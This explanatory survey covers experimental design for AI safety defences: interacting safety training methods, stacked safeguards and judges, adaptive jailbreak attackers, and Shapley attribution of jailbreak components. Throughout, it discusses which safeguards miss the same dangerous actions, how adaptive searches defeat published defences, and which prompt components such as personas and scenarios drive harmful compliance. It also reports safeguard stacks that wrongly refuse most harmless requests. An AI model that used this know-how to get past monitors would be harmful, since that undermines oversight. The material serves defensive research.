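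OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same kind of documents in a model similar to o4-mini. It compares three versions of the model. One was trained on good-behaviour documents, one on bad-behaviour documents and one on neither, and all three then had identical reasoning training. On questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On tests of the model as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly. On chat tests, both versions trained on the documents did as well as or better than the version trained on neither, and on one benchmark the bad-behaviour version did better than the good-behaviour version.

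The bad-behaviour documents were a matched replacement for the good-behaviour ones, with the same topic and the same 340 million tokens. They improved results on the chat tests about as much, so the gain more likely came from the topic itself or the extra training than from good examples. If OpenAI had compared only good-behaviour documents with no documents, the gain would have seemed to come from the good examples.

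### What nested stages leave out

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six versions of a small open model, SmolLM2-1.7B, that other researchers had trained. The versions differ in four components: a filter that keeps only text rated safe, unsafe text rephrased as educational material, metatags that label text as harmful or safe, and dialogues containing refusals. The team gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then edited the model to weaken refusal and repeated the test.

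| Filter | Rephrased text | Metatags | Refusals | Refusal of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Drops after the edit |
| Yes | No | No | No | Drops after the edit |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Highest before the edit, but many refusals lost |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | High, with a small drop |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Edit has less effect than without refusals |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, with the smallest drop |

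The first three rows are nested. The last four cross metatags with refusals in a two-by-two design, and all four include the filter and the rephrased text.

A fully nested study, with metatags added last, would have measured their effect only in the presence of the other three components. The two-by-two part also measures it without refusals. But metatags have eight simple effects, one for each combination of the other three components, and six are still unmeasured. Metatags may protect a model only if it has also read rephrased versions of unsafe text, since a filter that removes everything unsafe leaves few contrasts to label. Training a model with the filter and metatags but no rephrased text would test this. Training one with metatags on raw data would show whether a developer could skip the filter.

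The same gap affects the main conclusion of Agnihotri and colleagues, that safety training that relies only on refusals is the most fragile kind. None of the six versions has refusals without the filter and rephrased text, and the version with refusals withstood the edit better than the same recipe without them.

The table also shows why the experiment should include the edit. Before the edit, the version with only filtered and rephrased text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, so metatags and refusals would have looked useless. Their benefit appeared only after the edit. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each refusal rate comes from 50 prompts. An interaction in the drop from before to after the edit combines eight such rates. If all eight were near 80%, its standard error would be about 16 points, or less if the results for the same prompt are correlated.

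### 144 ordered pairs of defences

Developers often add defences to a model that already has some. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, on six open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They applied every ordered pair of defences that target different risks, for 24 pairs per model and 144 in total. Of these, 96 pair a safety defence with a privacy or fairness defence, and 48 pair a privacy defence with a fairness defence. None combines the two safety defences, so the study doesn't test whether two kinds of safety training help each other.

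The main measure is the relative regression rate, the share of the first defence's gain that the second one undoes:

relative regression rate = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first).

A rate of 0 means the second defence left the first defence's gain intact, 1 means it erased that gain, and a negative rate means it further lowered the risk that the first defence targeted. On the smallest Llama model, safety training cut the share of harmful answers from 65.35% to 46.70%, and a privacy defence then raised it to 50.95%. The privacy defence therefore reversed 4.25 of the 18.65 percentage points gained, a rate of 0.228.

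Meng and colleagues call a pair of defences a conflict if the second lowers its own target risk while the first's target risk rises by any amount. They found 57 conflicts among the 144 pairs. In 19 of these, the second defence undid less than 5% of the first one's gain, and in the mildest case privacy risk rose from 3.09% to 3.12%. They trained each composition once and warn that the count describes only those runs. Many of the mild conflicts could disappear if the training were repeated.

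Adversarial safety training, which trains the model against small disturbances to its input, undid between 19% and 72% of the gain from an earlier fairness defence. This happened in all 12 cases, covering two fairness methods and six models, which is too regular to be chance.

### The order of two defences

The next table uses the study's published scores to compare the final models for two defences. DPO (direct preference optimisation), the safety defence, trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. NPO (negative preference optimisation), the privacy defence, makes the answers that the model should forget less likely. The figures are the share of 404 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

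| Model | Neither | DPO | NPO | DPO, then NPO | NPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 65.4% | 46.7% | 54.2% | 51.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama, 8B | 70.5% | 52.9% | 69.0% | 40.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemma, 2B | 56.9% | 40.5% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemma, 7B | 65.9% | 26.7% | 52.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 57.2% | 44.7% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 68.1% | 55.3% | 64.1% | 54.5% | 43.7% |

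On the 1B Llama model, the final rate is 51.0% when DPO comes first and 25.9% when NPO does. If the effects of the two defences simply added up, the rate would be 35.6%, so they interfere with each other by 15 points in the first order and reinforce each other by 10 in the second. The pattern reverses on the 8B Llama model, where they reinforce each other by 10 points with DPO first and interfere by 16 with NPO first. The 25-point gap on the 1B model could be ordinary noise if identical training runs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and one run per composition is not enough to rule that out.

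The same training order can also affect models differently. Adding NPO after DPO undid 70% of the safety gain on the 2B Gemma model, but on the 7B Gemma model it further lowered the rate of harmful answers, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

The 2B Gemma model also shows a weakness in the relative regression rate. The rate is 0.697 with DPO first, one of the worst conflicts in the study, and 0 with NPO first. Yet the DPO-first model ends up safer, giving harmful answers to 51.9% of requests, compared with 60.8% for the NPO-first model. This happens because the rate measures safety when DPO comes first and privacy when NPO comes first. With NPO first, it leaves out the damage that NPO does to safety, which raises harmful answers from 56.9% to 80.8%. A developer choosing between the two orders should compare the final models on every risk.

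Meng and colleagues examined 11 cases to find out why adding a second defence can weaken the first. They found the direction in the model's internal activity associated with the first risk, and checked whether the two defences shifted activity in opposite ways along it. They did in all eight cases where protection weakened and in none of the other three. The team then retrained six conflicting combinations with a penalty for opposing shifts. The first defence's gain survived in all six, and the second kept at least 97% of its own. This is good evidence that opposing shifts cause some conflicts, though the team chose the cases and hasn't tested the penalty more widely.

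*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) crossed three training methods with three models and found that both method and architecture shaped how refusal works internally. Each trained version of a model received only one method, so the design can't show the effect of combining methods.

### Sharing one training budget

An experimenter can add a component to a recipe without removing anything, which makes training longer, or keep the total amount of training fixed, which leaves less for everything else. The same component can have different effects under the two choices.

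In an invented example, the training set is fixed at 100 units of data, and each of two safety components takes up 20. This leaves 100 units of ordinary data in the bare recipe, 80 with either component and 60 with both. If those amounts of ordinary data alone lead the model to complete 50%, 48% and 43% of ordinary tasks, the interaction is 43 − 48 − 48 + 50 = −3 points, even though neither component changes the other's effect. Adding the components to the full 100 units of ordinary data avoids this problem, but the recipe with both then has 40% more training data than the bare recipe.

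Kang and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed. The full recipe went through its 2,740 recordings three times. If recordings are about equally long, a version with only the 2,199 ordinary ones would go through them about 3.7 times in the same number of steps. The measured effect of adding safety data therefore includes the effect of fewer passes through the ordinary recordings. Measuring the effect of the safety data alone would require keeping the number of those passes constant and filling the remaining steps with neutral recordings.

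Sequential studies need a similar control, because any further training can weaken what a model learned earlier. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, includes such a control. In 77.1% of its 166 tests, a risk that the defence didn't target changed significantly. The paper calls these changes interactions, but they are side effects of single defences. For four cases where the other risk had risen, the researchers gave the original model the same amount of harmless fine-tuning instead of the defence. This didn't raise the risk, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase in those cases.

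The 144 ordered pairs have no such control, and their defences involve very different amounts of training. Adversarial training used five passes through its data, compared with two for DPO, and a learning rate 200 times that of DPO. Adversarial training's 12 conflicts with fairness may come from something specific to the method or from the size of the update. Fine-tuning on harmless data after each fairness defence, with the same settings as adversarial training, would help to separate the two explanations.

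## Experiments on stacked safeguards and attackers who adapt

The defences in the last section changed the model itself. Developers also stack filters and other safeguards around a finished model, hoping that one will stop an attack that another misses. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that layered protection fails when every layer misses the same attack. How much a safeguard adds therefore depends on which attacks the others already stop.

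### When two safeguards miss the same attacks

Suppose two safeguards see the same attacks, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. If the first misses a share p₁ of the attacks and the second misses p₂, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the safeguards fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks.

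In a hypothetical example, every attack succeeds on the unprotected model, and each of two safeguards alone misses 20% of attacks. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

The second safeguard alone lowers attack success by 80 percentage points. When added to the first, it lowers attack success by a further 16 points if the two safeguards fail independently, and by 8 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. The interaction is therefore 64 points even for independent safeguards, which is a floor effect, and the correlation adds another 8.

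In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action miss the same dangerous actions. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Fixed text-matching rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

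A safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the dangerous actions that any trio of judges had missed. A crude blocklist missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three of those that each trio had missed.

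### Three quantities that look alike

The identity applies only when both safeguards receive the same prompts, but an attacker may write a different prompt for each. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) therefore separates three quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Can an attacker get the same request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each? |
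| Same prompts missed | Send identical prompts to each safeguard | Do both safeguards fail on one prompt? |
| Assembled stack defeated | Attack all the safeguards together | What can an attacker get past the whole system? |

Testing safeguards separately doesn't show whether an attacker can get past them together. Suppose one prompt gets a request past a filter and another gets it past a guard model. If each safeguard would catch the prompt written for the other, neither prompt defeats both, but an attacker working against both may find a third prompt that does. Safeguards also act in sequence, so one that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives.

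### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on Vicuna-7B, then on Llama-2-7b-chat. Both are small open models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The seven safeguards were two statistical filters on the prompt text, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the target model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The attacker was an automated search that knew which safeguard it faced. It tried 100 harmful requests, and the team ran every search three times.

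The search is partly random, so the team first compared repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard. The same requests tended to succeed across runs, with an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. Some requests succeed nearly every time, so two safeguards could show this much correlation without sharing any particular weakness.

Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, the 15 without the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three baseline estimates spanned 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from a repeat of the same attack. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded on the unprotected model cut the average correlation of these 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards still don't fail independently, but their shared failures can't be traced to particular pairings from this experiment.

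The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, which might suggest that the guard complements the others well. But attacks succeeded on just 3% of requests behind the guard, compared with 72% behind one of the filters. With rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))) = √(0.03 × 0.28 / (0.72 × 0.97)) = 0.11,

and 0.11 is what the team observed for this pair. Practically every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

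The team then sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard to see whether they missed the same ones. One filter and one probe had perfectly correlated failures because neither blocked any prompts. The team could tell because they had also sent the prompts to the unprotected model and got identical results. A high block rate can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it.

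The team predicted the stack's failure rate by counting the requests that had succeeded against every safeguard separately. For the six safeguards other than the guard, the predicted rate on Vicuna was 47.3%, but 57.3% of requests succeeded when the team attacked the six together. The best of the six alone allowed 64.7%, so stacking lowered the failure rate by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted 17.4.

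Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the assembled safeguards, but randomness in the attack could also produce it. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests. Their correlation is 0.620, so by the identity both succeed on only about 67%. The method would therefore predict a 67% success rate against two safeguards that do nothing, when the true rate is 74%. That 7-point gap is similar to the gaps for the four real pairs the team attacked (6.7 to 8.7 points), and requiring success in six separate runs would widen it.

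### The price in harmless requests

False refusals give much better evidence of interaction, because no random search is involved. The team sent Vicuna 100 harmless requests with one safeguard in place at a time, and it failed to answer 60 of them under at least one safeguard. With all seven safeguards together, it failed to answer 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had stopped. The result was the same in all three repeats. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change how the model produces its answer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

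The guard model alone allowed 3.0% of attacks, with a false refusal rate of 26%. The full stack allowed 2.3%, with a false refusal rate of 83%. Adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals by 57 percentage points, while the gain in security was too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless requests, though the unprotected model already refused most of them.

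On this evidence, the guard looks like the only active ingredient. But the team also tested a second attacker, a language model with about a thirtieth of the first attacker's search budget.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the automated search | Success of the language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |

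The guard lowers attack success by 71 points against the search attacker but by only 3 against the language-model attacker. The refusal prompt has no effect on the search attacker and lowers the language-model attacker's success by 15 points. A developer who tested only the search attacker would keep the guard and drop the prompt, and one who tested only the language-model attacker would do the reverse. The language-model attacker's smaller budget probably explains why it did worse overall, but not why more of its attacks got past the guard.

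How well a defence works also depends on the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that one defence was the best of eleven on one open model and worse than no defence on another.

### CASCADE and selection in stages

In *CASCADE*, from September 2026, Luo and Han tested a wider range of combinations. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, which act at three stages: guards on the input, changes to the input, and guards on the output. They narrowed these down in four steps:

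1. They chose five attacks that worked well on unprotected models.
2. At each stage, they kept the defences and combinations that did the least damage to ordinary answers.
3. They tested those against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and picked the best for security, usefulness or low memory use.
4. They combined their picks across stages.

Luo and Han describe this as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of combinations within and across stages. In earlier work on combinations, *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), Long, Wang and colleagues found that some defences make a model refuse more of everything, while others help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining two defences of the first kind increased both safety and wrongful refusals, while combining one of each kind gave a better balance.

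*CASCADE* includes every combination of three of its selected defences, so they form a complete factorial design: a pair of input guards, a safety reminder added to the request, and a pair of output guards. The table shows the average percentage reduction in attack success, relative to no defence, and the drop in a score for the quality of ordinary answers.

| Defences present | Cut in attack success | Loss in answer quality |
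|---|---|---|
| Input guards | 82.3% | 7.0% |
| Reminder | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| Output guards | 83.7% | 7.4% |
| Input guards and reminder | 85.6% | 8.1% |
| Input and output guards | 94.6% | 7.8% |
| Reminder and output guards | 83.7% | 9.2% |
| All three | 96.7% | 10.2% |

The reminder contributes 18.1 points alone, 3.3 with the input guards, nothing with the output guards and 2.1 with both. The losses in quality also overlap. The safeguards' separate losses sum to 21.1%, but their combined loss is 10.2%. False refusals on Vicuna, by contrast, exceeded the prediction from the individual safeguards.

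The results for one attack, which disguises the request, differ from the averages. Averaged over the two models, the reminder alone lowered this attack's success rate only from 100% to 97%, but with both sets of guards in place, it lowered the rate from 18% to 7.5%. The reminder seems to help against this attack mainly when combined with the guards, but the 18% may be too high. The input guards alone stopped two other attacks completely, yet those attacks succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests once the output guards were added. Adding guards should not let more attacks through, so something else probably differed in the runs with both sets of guards and no reminder.

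Selecting defences step by step is risky if some of them work only in combination. The third step tests each defence without any from the other stages, so it would discard both the invented detector and the refusal rule, which work only as a pair. Two other additions to the prompt cut attack success by only about 2% and never reached the fourth step, so their effect behind a guard is unknown. Luo and Han acknowledge that two individually weak options might make a stronger pipeline. Testing a balanced fraction of the combinations across all three stages before dropping any option would be a good way to look for such pairs.

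The recommended combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they cut average attack success by 85% to 100%. But on Gemini, with the combination chosen for low memory use, one of the five attacks still succeeded on 57% of requests, and an attacker who can choose among the five will use that one.

### When the attacker changes from cell to cell

Attackers can also develop new attacks against a specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who exceeded 90% success against most of the defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

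Adaptive attackers make it harder to attribute a change in success rate to a safeguard. With a fixed set of attacks, a safeguard's simple effect is well defined because the same prompts are run with and without it. An adaptive attacker sends different prompts in each condition, so the difference in success rates combines the safeguard's effect on a given prompt with the effect of the attacker's response to the safeguard.

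The aggregator reduced attack success less when the attacker could adapt to it. On prompts from the search against unprotected Vicuna, it lowered attack success from 76% to 54%, or 22 points. When the attacker searched again with the aggregator in place, attack success was 60%, a reduction of 16 points. The reduction averaged 9 points over all three runs.

On Llama 2, the comparison was badly misleading. The search succeeded on 15% of requests without a safeguard and on 50% with the aggregator, but most of that increase came from better prompts rather than from the safeguard. The prompts found with the aggregator in place also succeeded 42% of the time on the unprotected model. The attacks on protected models had started from the results of the unprotected attack, so they had more search in total.

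In an experiment with an adaptive attacker, the experimenter has to specify the attacker as carefully as the safeguards. Every cell needs the same search budget and starting point. The experimenter also has to decide what the attacker knows, because an attacker who knows which safeguards are present may do much better than one who has to guess. Since searches are random, each cell needs several of them, just as a training recipe needs several seeds.

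Fixed attacks still permit a clean comparison for some purposes. Many real attackers reuse public jailbreaks without adapting them. Fixed prompts are also the only way to measure whether two safeguards miss the same inputs, and Yang's contrast between two judges and a judge with rules depends on them. But the results are specific to the attacks chosen. One of the filters on Vicuna blocked every prompt of one kind and none of another, so its measured effect could range from no protection to complete protection, depending on the mix of prompts. Yang also warns that the apparent independence of the rules and the judges does not assure protection against an attack aimed at what both miss.

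The two approaches can share one experiment, with the attacker as a factor whose levels are a fixed set of prompts, an adaptive search with a small budget and an adaptive search with a large budget. The adaptive levels would need many prompt evaluations. Alotaibi and Ahmed evaluated about 1.7 million candidate prompts in the main search for eight cells on Vicuna, which covered no safeguard and each of the seven safeguards alone. At that rate, all 128 combinations would take about 28 million. Because every cell needs its own search, running a 16-cell fraction would reduce that to 3.5 million.

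## Attribution from collected attacks and by Shapley values

Researchers can search for active ingredients in the thousands of jailbreaks already available in papers, public code and online forums, without writing new prompts. But attackers chose the components of these jailbreaks, often because they expected them to work together, so the components' effects are hard to separate. Randomising the components solves this problem but doesn't determine how to divide the credit for a joint effect among them. Shapley values are the best-known rule for dividing it.

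### Predicting which attacks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. Depending on the model, the median method succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, and the best method on 14% to more than 90%.

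The team then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, to predict whether the attack would succeed. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. On new attempts using methods they had been trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the team left one method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It stayed above 70% only on Ministral.

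Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, but the probes may instead have learned to recognise the methods. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could predict success well just by identifying the method, which would not help with a new method. The results on the held-out tests are also hard to compare with the 50% baseline. Each test seems to include all 300 requests for a method, whether or not the attack worked, so accuracy depends partly on how often that method succeeds.

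The team also shifted the models' internal activity in the directions that the probes associated with success or failure. With the best kind of probe, this raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 41.0%, or lowered it to 4.8%. Activity in these directions therefore influences compliance, but the experiment doesn't show which components of a prompt produce it.

### Components that occur together

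A comparison is confounded when the groups also differ in something else that affects the outcome. Collected jailbreaks have many such differences. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sentences in a well-known collection of templates by function. The roleplay templates had 34 placeholders for the harmful request, which suggests roughly 34 templates. They also had 81 sentences that introduced a scene, 208 that described a character, 83 that set out tasks and 81 that specified or restricted the answer. These are totals across templates, but they suggest that a template with a persona usually has a scenario and instructions too.

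The success rates Chowdhury and colleagues measured for roleplay prompts show how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher collects 100 prompts without a persona, in these invented proportions.

| Components present | Prompts in the collection | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | 13.9% |
| Scenario only | 5 | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions only | 5 | 26.4% |
| Both | 45 | 65.8% |

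Prompts with a scenario average 61.2% and prompts without one average 15.2%, so the scenario appears to add 46 points. In the experiment, it added 5.4 points without the closing instructions and 39.4 with them. Comparing the averages overstates even the larger effect because 45 of the 50 prompts with a scenario also have closing instructions, compared with 5 of the 50 without a scenario.

A researcher who has recorded the closing instructions can compare prompts that share them, but only ten prompts have one component without the other. Unrecorded differences are a bigger problem because the researcher can't match prompts on them. For example, skilled attackers may use more components and write each one better. People also mostly share attacks that worked, so many failed combinations are missing from the collection. Component network meta-analysis has a similar weakness, since nobody assigns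 components to trials at random.

### A causal graph from 100 templates

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, tried to infer causes from data of this kind. They combined 100 attack templates, some public and some their own, with 50 harmful requests, and sent the 5,000 prompts to seven models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They coded each prompt for 37 features, using fixed rules for features such as length and GPT-4o for others such as tone. They also sorted the responses into five types, including harmful answers, warnings and refusals.

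The Causal Analyst system learns a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one item directly affects another. A language model encodes each prompt, and a second neural network searches for a loop-free graph that can reconstruct the data. The researchers ruled out all but 628 of the 1,764 possible arrows in advance, and the final graph has 213. In this graph, the direct causes of harmful answers include giving the model a positive character, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information.

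These arrows represent causes only if no unrecorded factor affects both a feature and the answer, which is unlikely for attack templates. The coding must also be accurate, and the arrows that the team ruled out must be impossible. Most of the features belong to the template, so the 35,000 attempts contain only a little over 100 different combinations of them, which isn't many for separating the effects of 37 features.

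The lists of direct causes also overlap, with four of the five main causes of harmful answers among the five main causes of refusals. A shared feature may well make one outcome more likely and the other less likely, but the lists don't give the direction of its effect, so a defender can't tell from them which features are dangerous.

As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between features and answers, and learned the graph again. The new graph had only 78 arrows, so the original reflects associations in the data. But shuffling removes confounded associations as well as causal ones, so the check can't distinguish between them.

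Their rewriting experiment is better evidence. They trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features the graph had picked out. On their own data, the rewritten prompts raised attack success from 23.7% to 28.0% on a Qwen model and from 14.3% to 15.1% on Llama 3. Padding the prompts to a similar length raised attack success by at most one percentage point on Qwen and slightly lowered it on Llama 3. Length alone doesn't explain the gain on Qwen, but almost any competent rewriting might produce one. A more informative control would be a rewriter that strengthens features the graph did not pick out.

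In a randomised test of the same features, a coin toss would decide whether each prompt had each feature. Apart from chance, each feature's presence would then be unrelated to the other features and to anything unrecorded. With 5,000 prompts, the researcher would estimate each main effect by comparing about 2,500 prompts that had the feature with about 2,500 that didn't, and the standard error on one model would be at most about 1.4 percentage points. For any two features, each of the four combinations would appear in about 1,250 prompts, so the researcher could also estimate interactions.

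Some features can't vary independently. For example, adding steps to a task also lengthens the prompt. Random combinations of features are also less typical of real attacks than the combinations found in collected attacks. Collected attacks are therefore a good source of features to test, and a factorial experiment can then measure their effects.

### Six orders of inclusion

In the roleplay experiment, the main effects sum to 75.7 points, but the full wrapper raised harmful compliance by only 66.3. Shapley values always sum to the full wrapper's effect. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants.

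A component's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it across every order in which the components could be added one at a time. Three components can be added in six orders. These orders are used only in the calculation, and the persona still comes first in the prompt. The figures are in percentage points.

| Order of inclusion | Persona adds | Scenario adds | Closing instructions add | Total |
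|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, scenario, instructions | 3.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 | 66.3 |
| Persona, instructions, scenario | 3.8 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 66.3 |
| Scenario, persona, instructions | 31.2 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 66.3 |
| Scenario, instructions, persona | 14.4 | 5.4 | 46.5 | 66.3 |
| Instructions, persona, scenario | 24.5 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 66.3 |
| Instructions, scenario, persona | 14.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 | 66.3 |
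| **Average (Shapley value)** | **15.35** | **23.60** | **27.35** | **66.3** |

Each row starts at the bare request and ends at the full wrapper, so its three steps sum to 66.3, and so do the steps' averages across rows. An ablation table that adds components cumulatively, one at a time, gives a single row of this calculation.

For n components, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

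where v is the outcome, here harmful compliance, and the sum runs over every set S of the other components, with s the number of components in S. With three components, a component's effect on the bare request and its effect in the full wrapper each get a weight of one-third, and the two effects in between get one-sixth each. A main effect weights all four equally.

| | Persona | Scenario | Closing instructions | Sum |
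|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15.4 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 66.3 |
| Main effect | 18.5 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 75.7 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 14.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 73.4 |

Each component's Shapley value is 3.1 points below its main effect, a gap one-twelfth the size of the three-way term (−37.5). In any three-component experiment, this gap is the same for all the components, so both measures rank them identically. The gap between leave-one-out effects and Shapley values varies by component. The scenario's leave-one-out effect is 5.7 points above its Shapley value, while the persona's is about one point below.

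The Shapley values leave no trace of the interactions because the calculation divides each interaction equally among the components involved. The persona gets its effect alone, half of its interaction with each other component (measured with the third absent) and a third of the three-way term:

3.8 + 27.4/2 + 20.7/2 − 37.5/3 = 15.35.

Very different systems can therefore have the same Shapley values. The invented request filter and answer filter duplicate each other, while the detector and refusal rule work only as a pair, yet each of the four has a value of 25 points.

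Like the main effects, the Shapley values rank the components differently when the outcome is non-refusal. The scenario then has the largest value at 31.7 points, followed by the closing instructions at 23.1 and the persona at 18.8.

### Valuing attacks by what they add to a defence

In game theory, the items that share the credit are called "players", and every set of players is assigned a value. In the roleplay calculation, the players are segments of a prompt. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses ten categories of attack as the players. The value of a set is how safe a model is after a developer defends it with examples of those attacks, either by training the model on them or by putting them in its prompt. The team measures safety on separate test attacks, and in one setting also penalises refusals of harmless requests.

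On Llama 3 8B, each category's success rate against the undefended model correlated only weakly with its value when used alone in a defence (rank correlation 0.215). Optimised suffixes had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh in value, while roleplay attacks ranked second despite never succeeding. With only ten categories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75. The values were also close together, at 0.904 for the most valuable category and 0.846 for the seventh.

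Those are values for single attacks, not Shapley values, which would require testing all 1,024 sets of the ten categories. To test fewer sets, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict the value of a set from its members. When it was trained on 150 sets of attacks tested on Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions for another 150 sets had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured values.

The team then looked for the best sets of two and four attacks for defending a Ministral model, whose value without a defence was 0.196.

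| How the team chose the attacks | Value of two attacks | Value of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest attack success | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Highest value alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Highest leave-one-out value | 0.645 | 0.562 |
| Step by step, adding the best partner | 0.854 | 0.940 |

The two attacks with the highest individual values made a worse pair than the average random pair. Keeping one of them and replacing the other raised the pair's value from 0.538 to 0.854. Attack success was, however, a fairly good guide for choosing four attacks.

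Zhou and colleagues tested selection by exact Shapley values only in simulation. They created 90 artificial games with 20 attacks each and calculated the value of all 1,048,576 sets in every game. For sets of three to nine attacks, choosing the attacks with the highest Shapley values achieved 61% to 69% of the possible improvement over a random set, while step-by-step selection achieved 83% to 85%. The team made some attacks redundant and others complementary, so the simulation can't show how often real attacks behave this way. It does show why choosing by rank is a problem, since two redundant attacks can both rank highly even though a developer needs only one.

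### Bricks, mortar and the division of credit

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: (1) the shares sum to the total, (2) interchangeable components get equal shares, (3) a component that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and (4) if an outcome is the sum of two others, each component's share is the sum of its shares in those two. A researcher does not have to require all four, and other rules also divide the full 66.3 points.

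| Rule | Persona | Scenario | Closing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15.4 | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Effect alone, plus an equal share of the rest | 18.7 | 20.3 | 27.4 |
| Total divided in proportion to effects alone | 11.6 | 16.5 | 38.2 |

Even with the Shapley rule, the shares depend on how the researcher lists the components. The detector and the refusal rule get 25 points each. If the researcher instead counts the refusal rule as two necessary parts, each of the three components gets 16.7 points, so the detector loses a third of its credit even though the system hasn't changed.

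In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) argued that when causes interact, their effect cannot be divided into an amount due to each. If two men lay bricks, one can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Lewontin was a geneticist writing about genes and environment. Other geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation in a trait such as height across a population, instead of one person's height. He objected that the answer then depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober likewise distinguished how much each cause contributed from how much difference it made.

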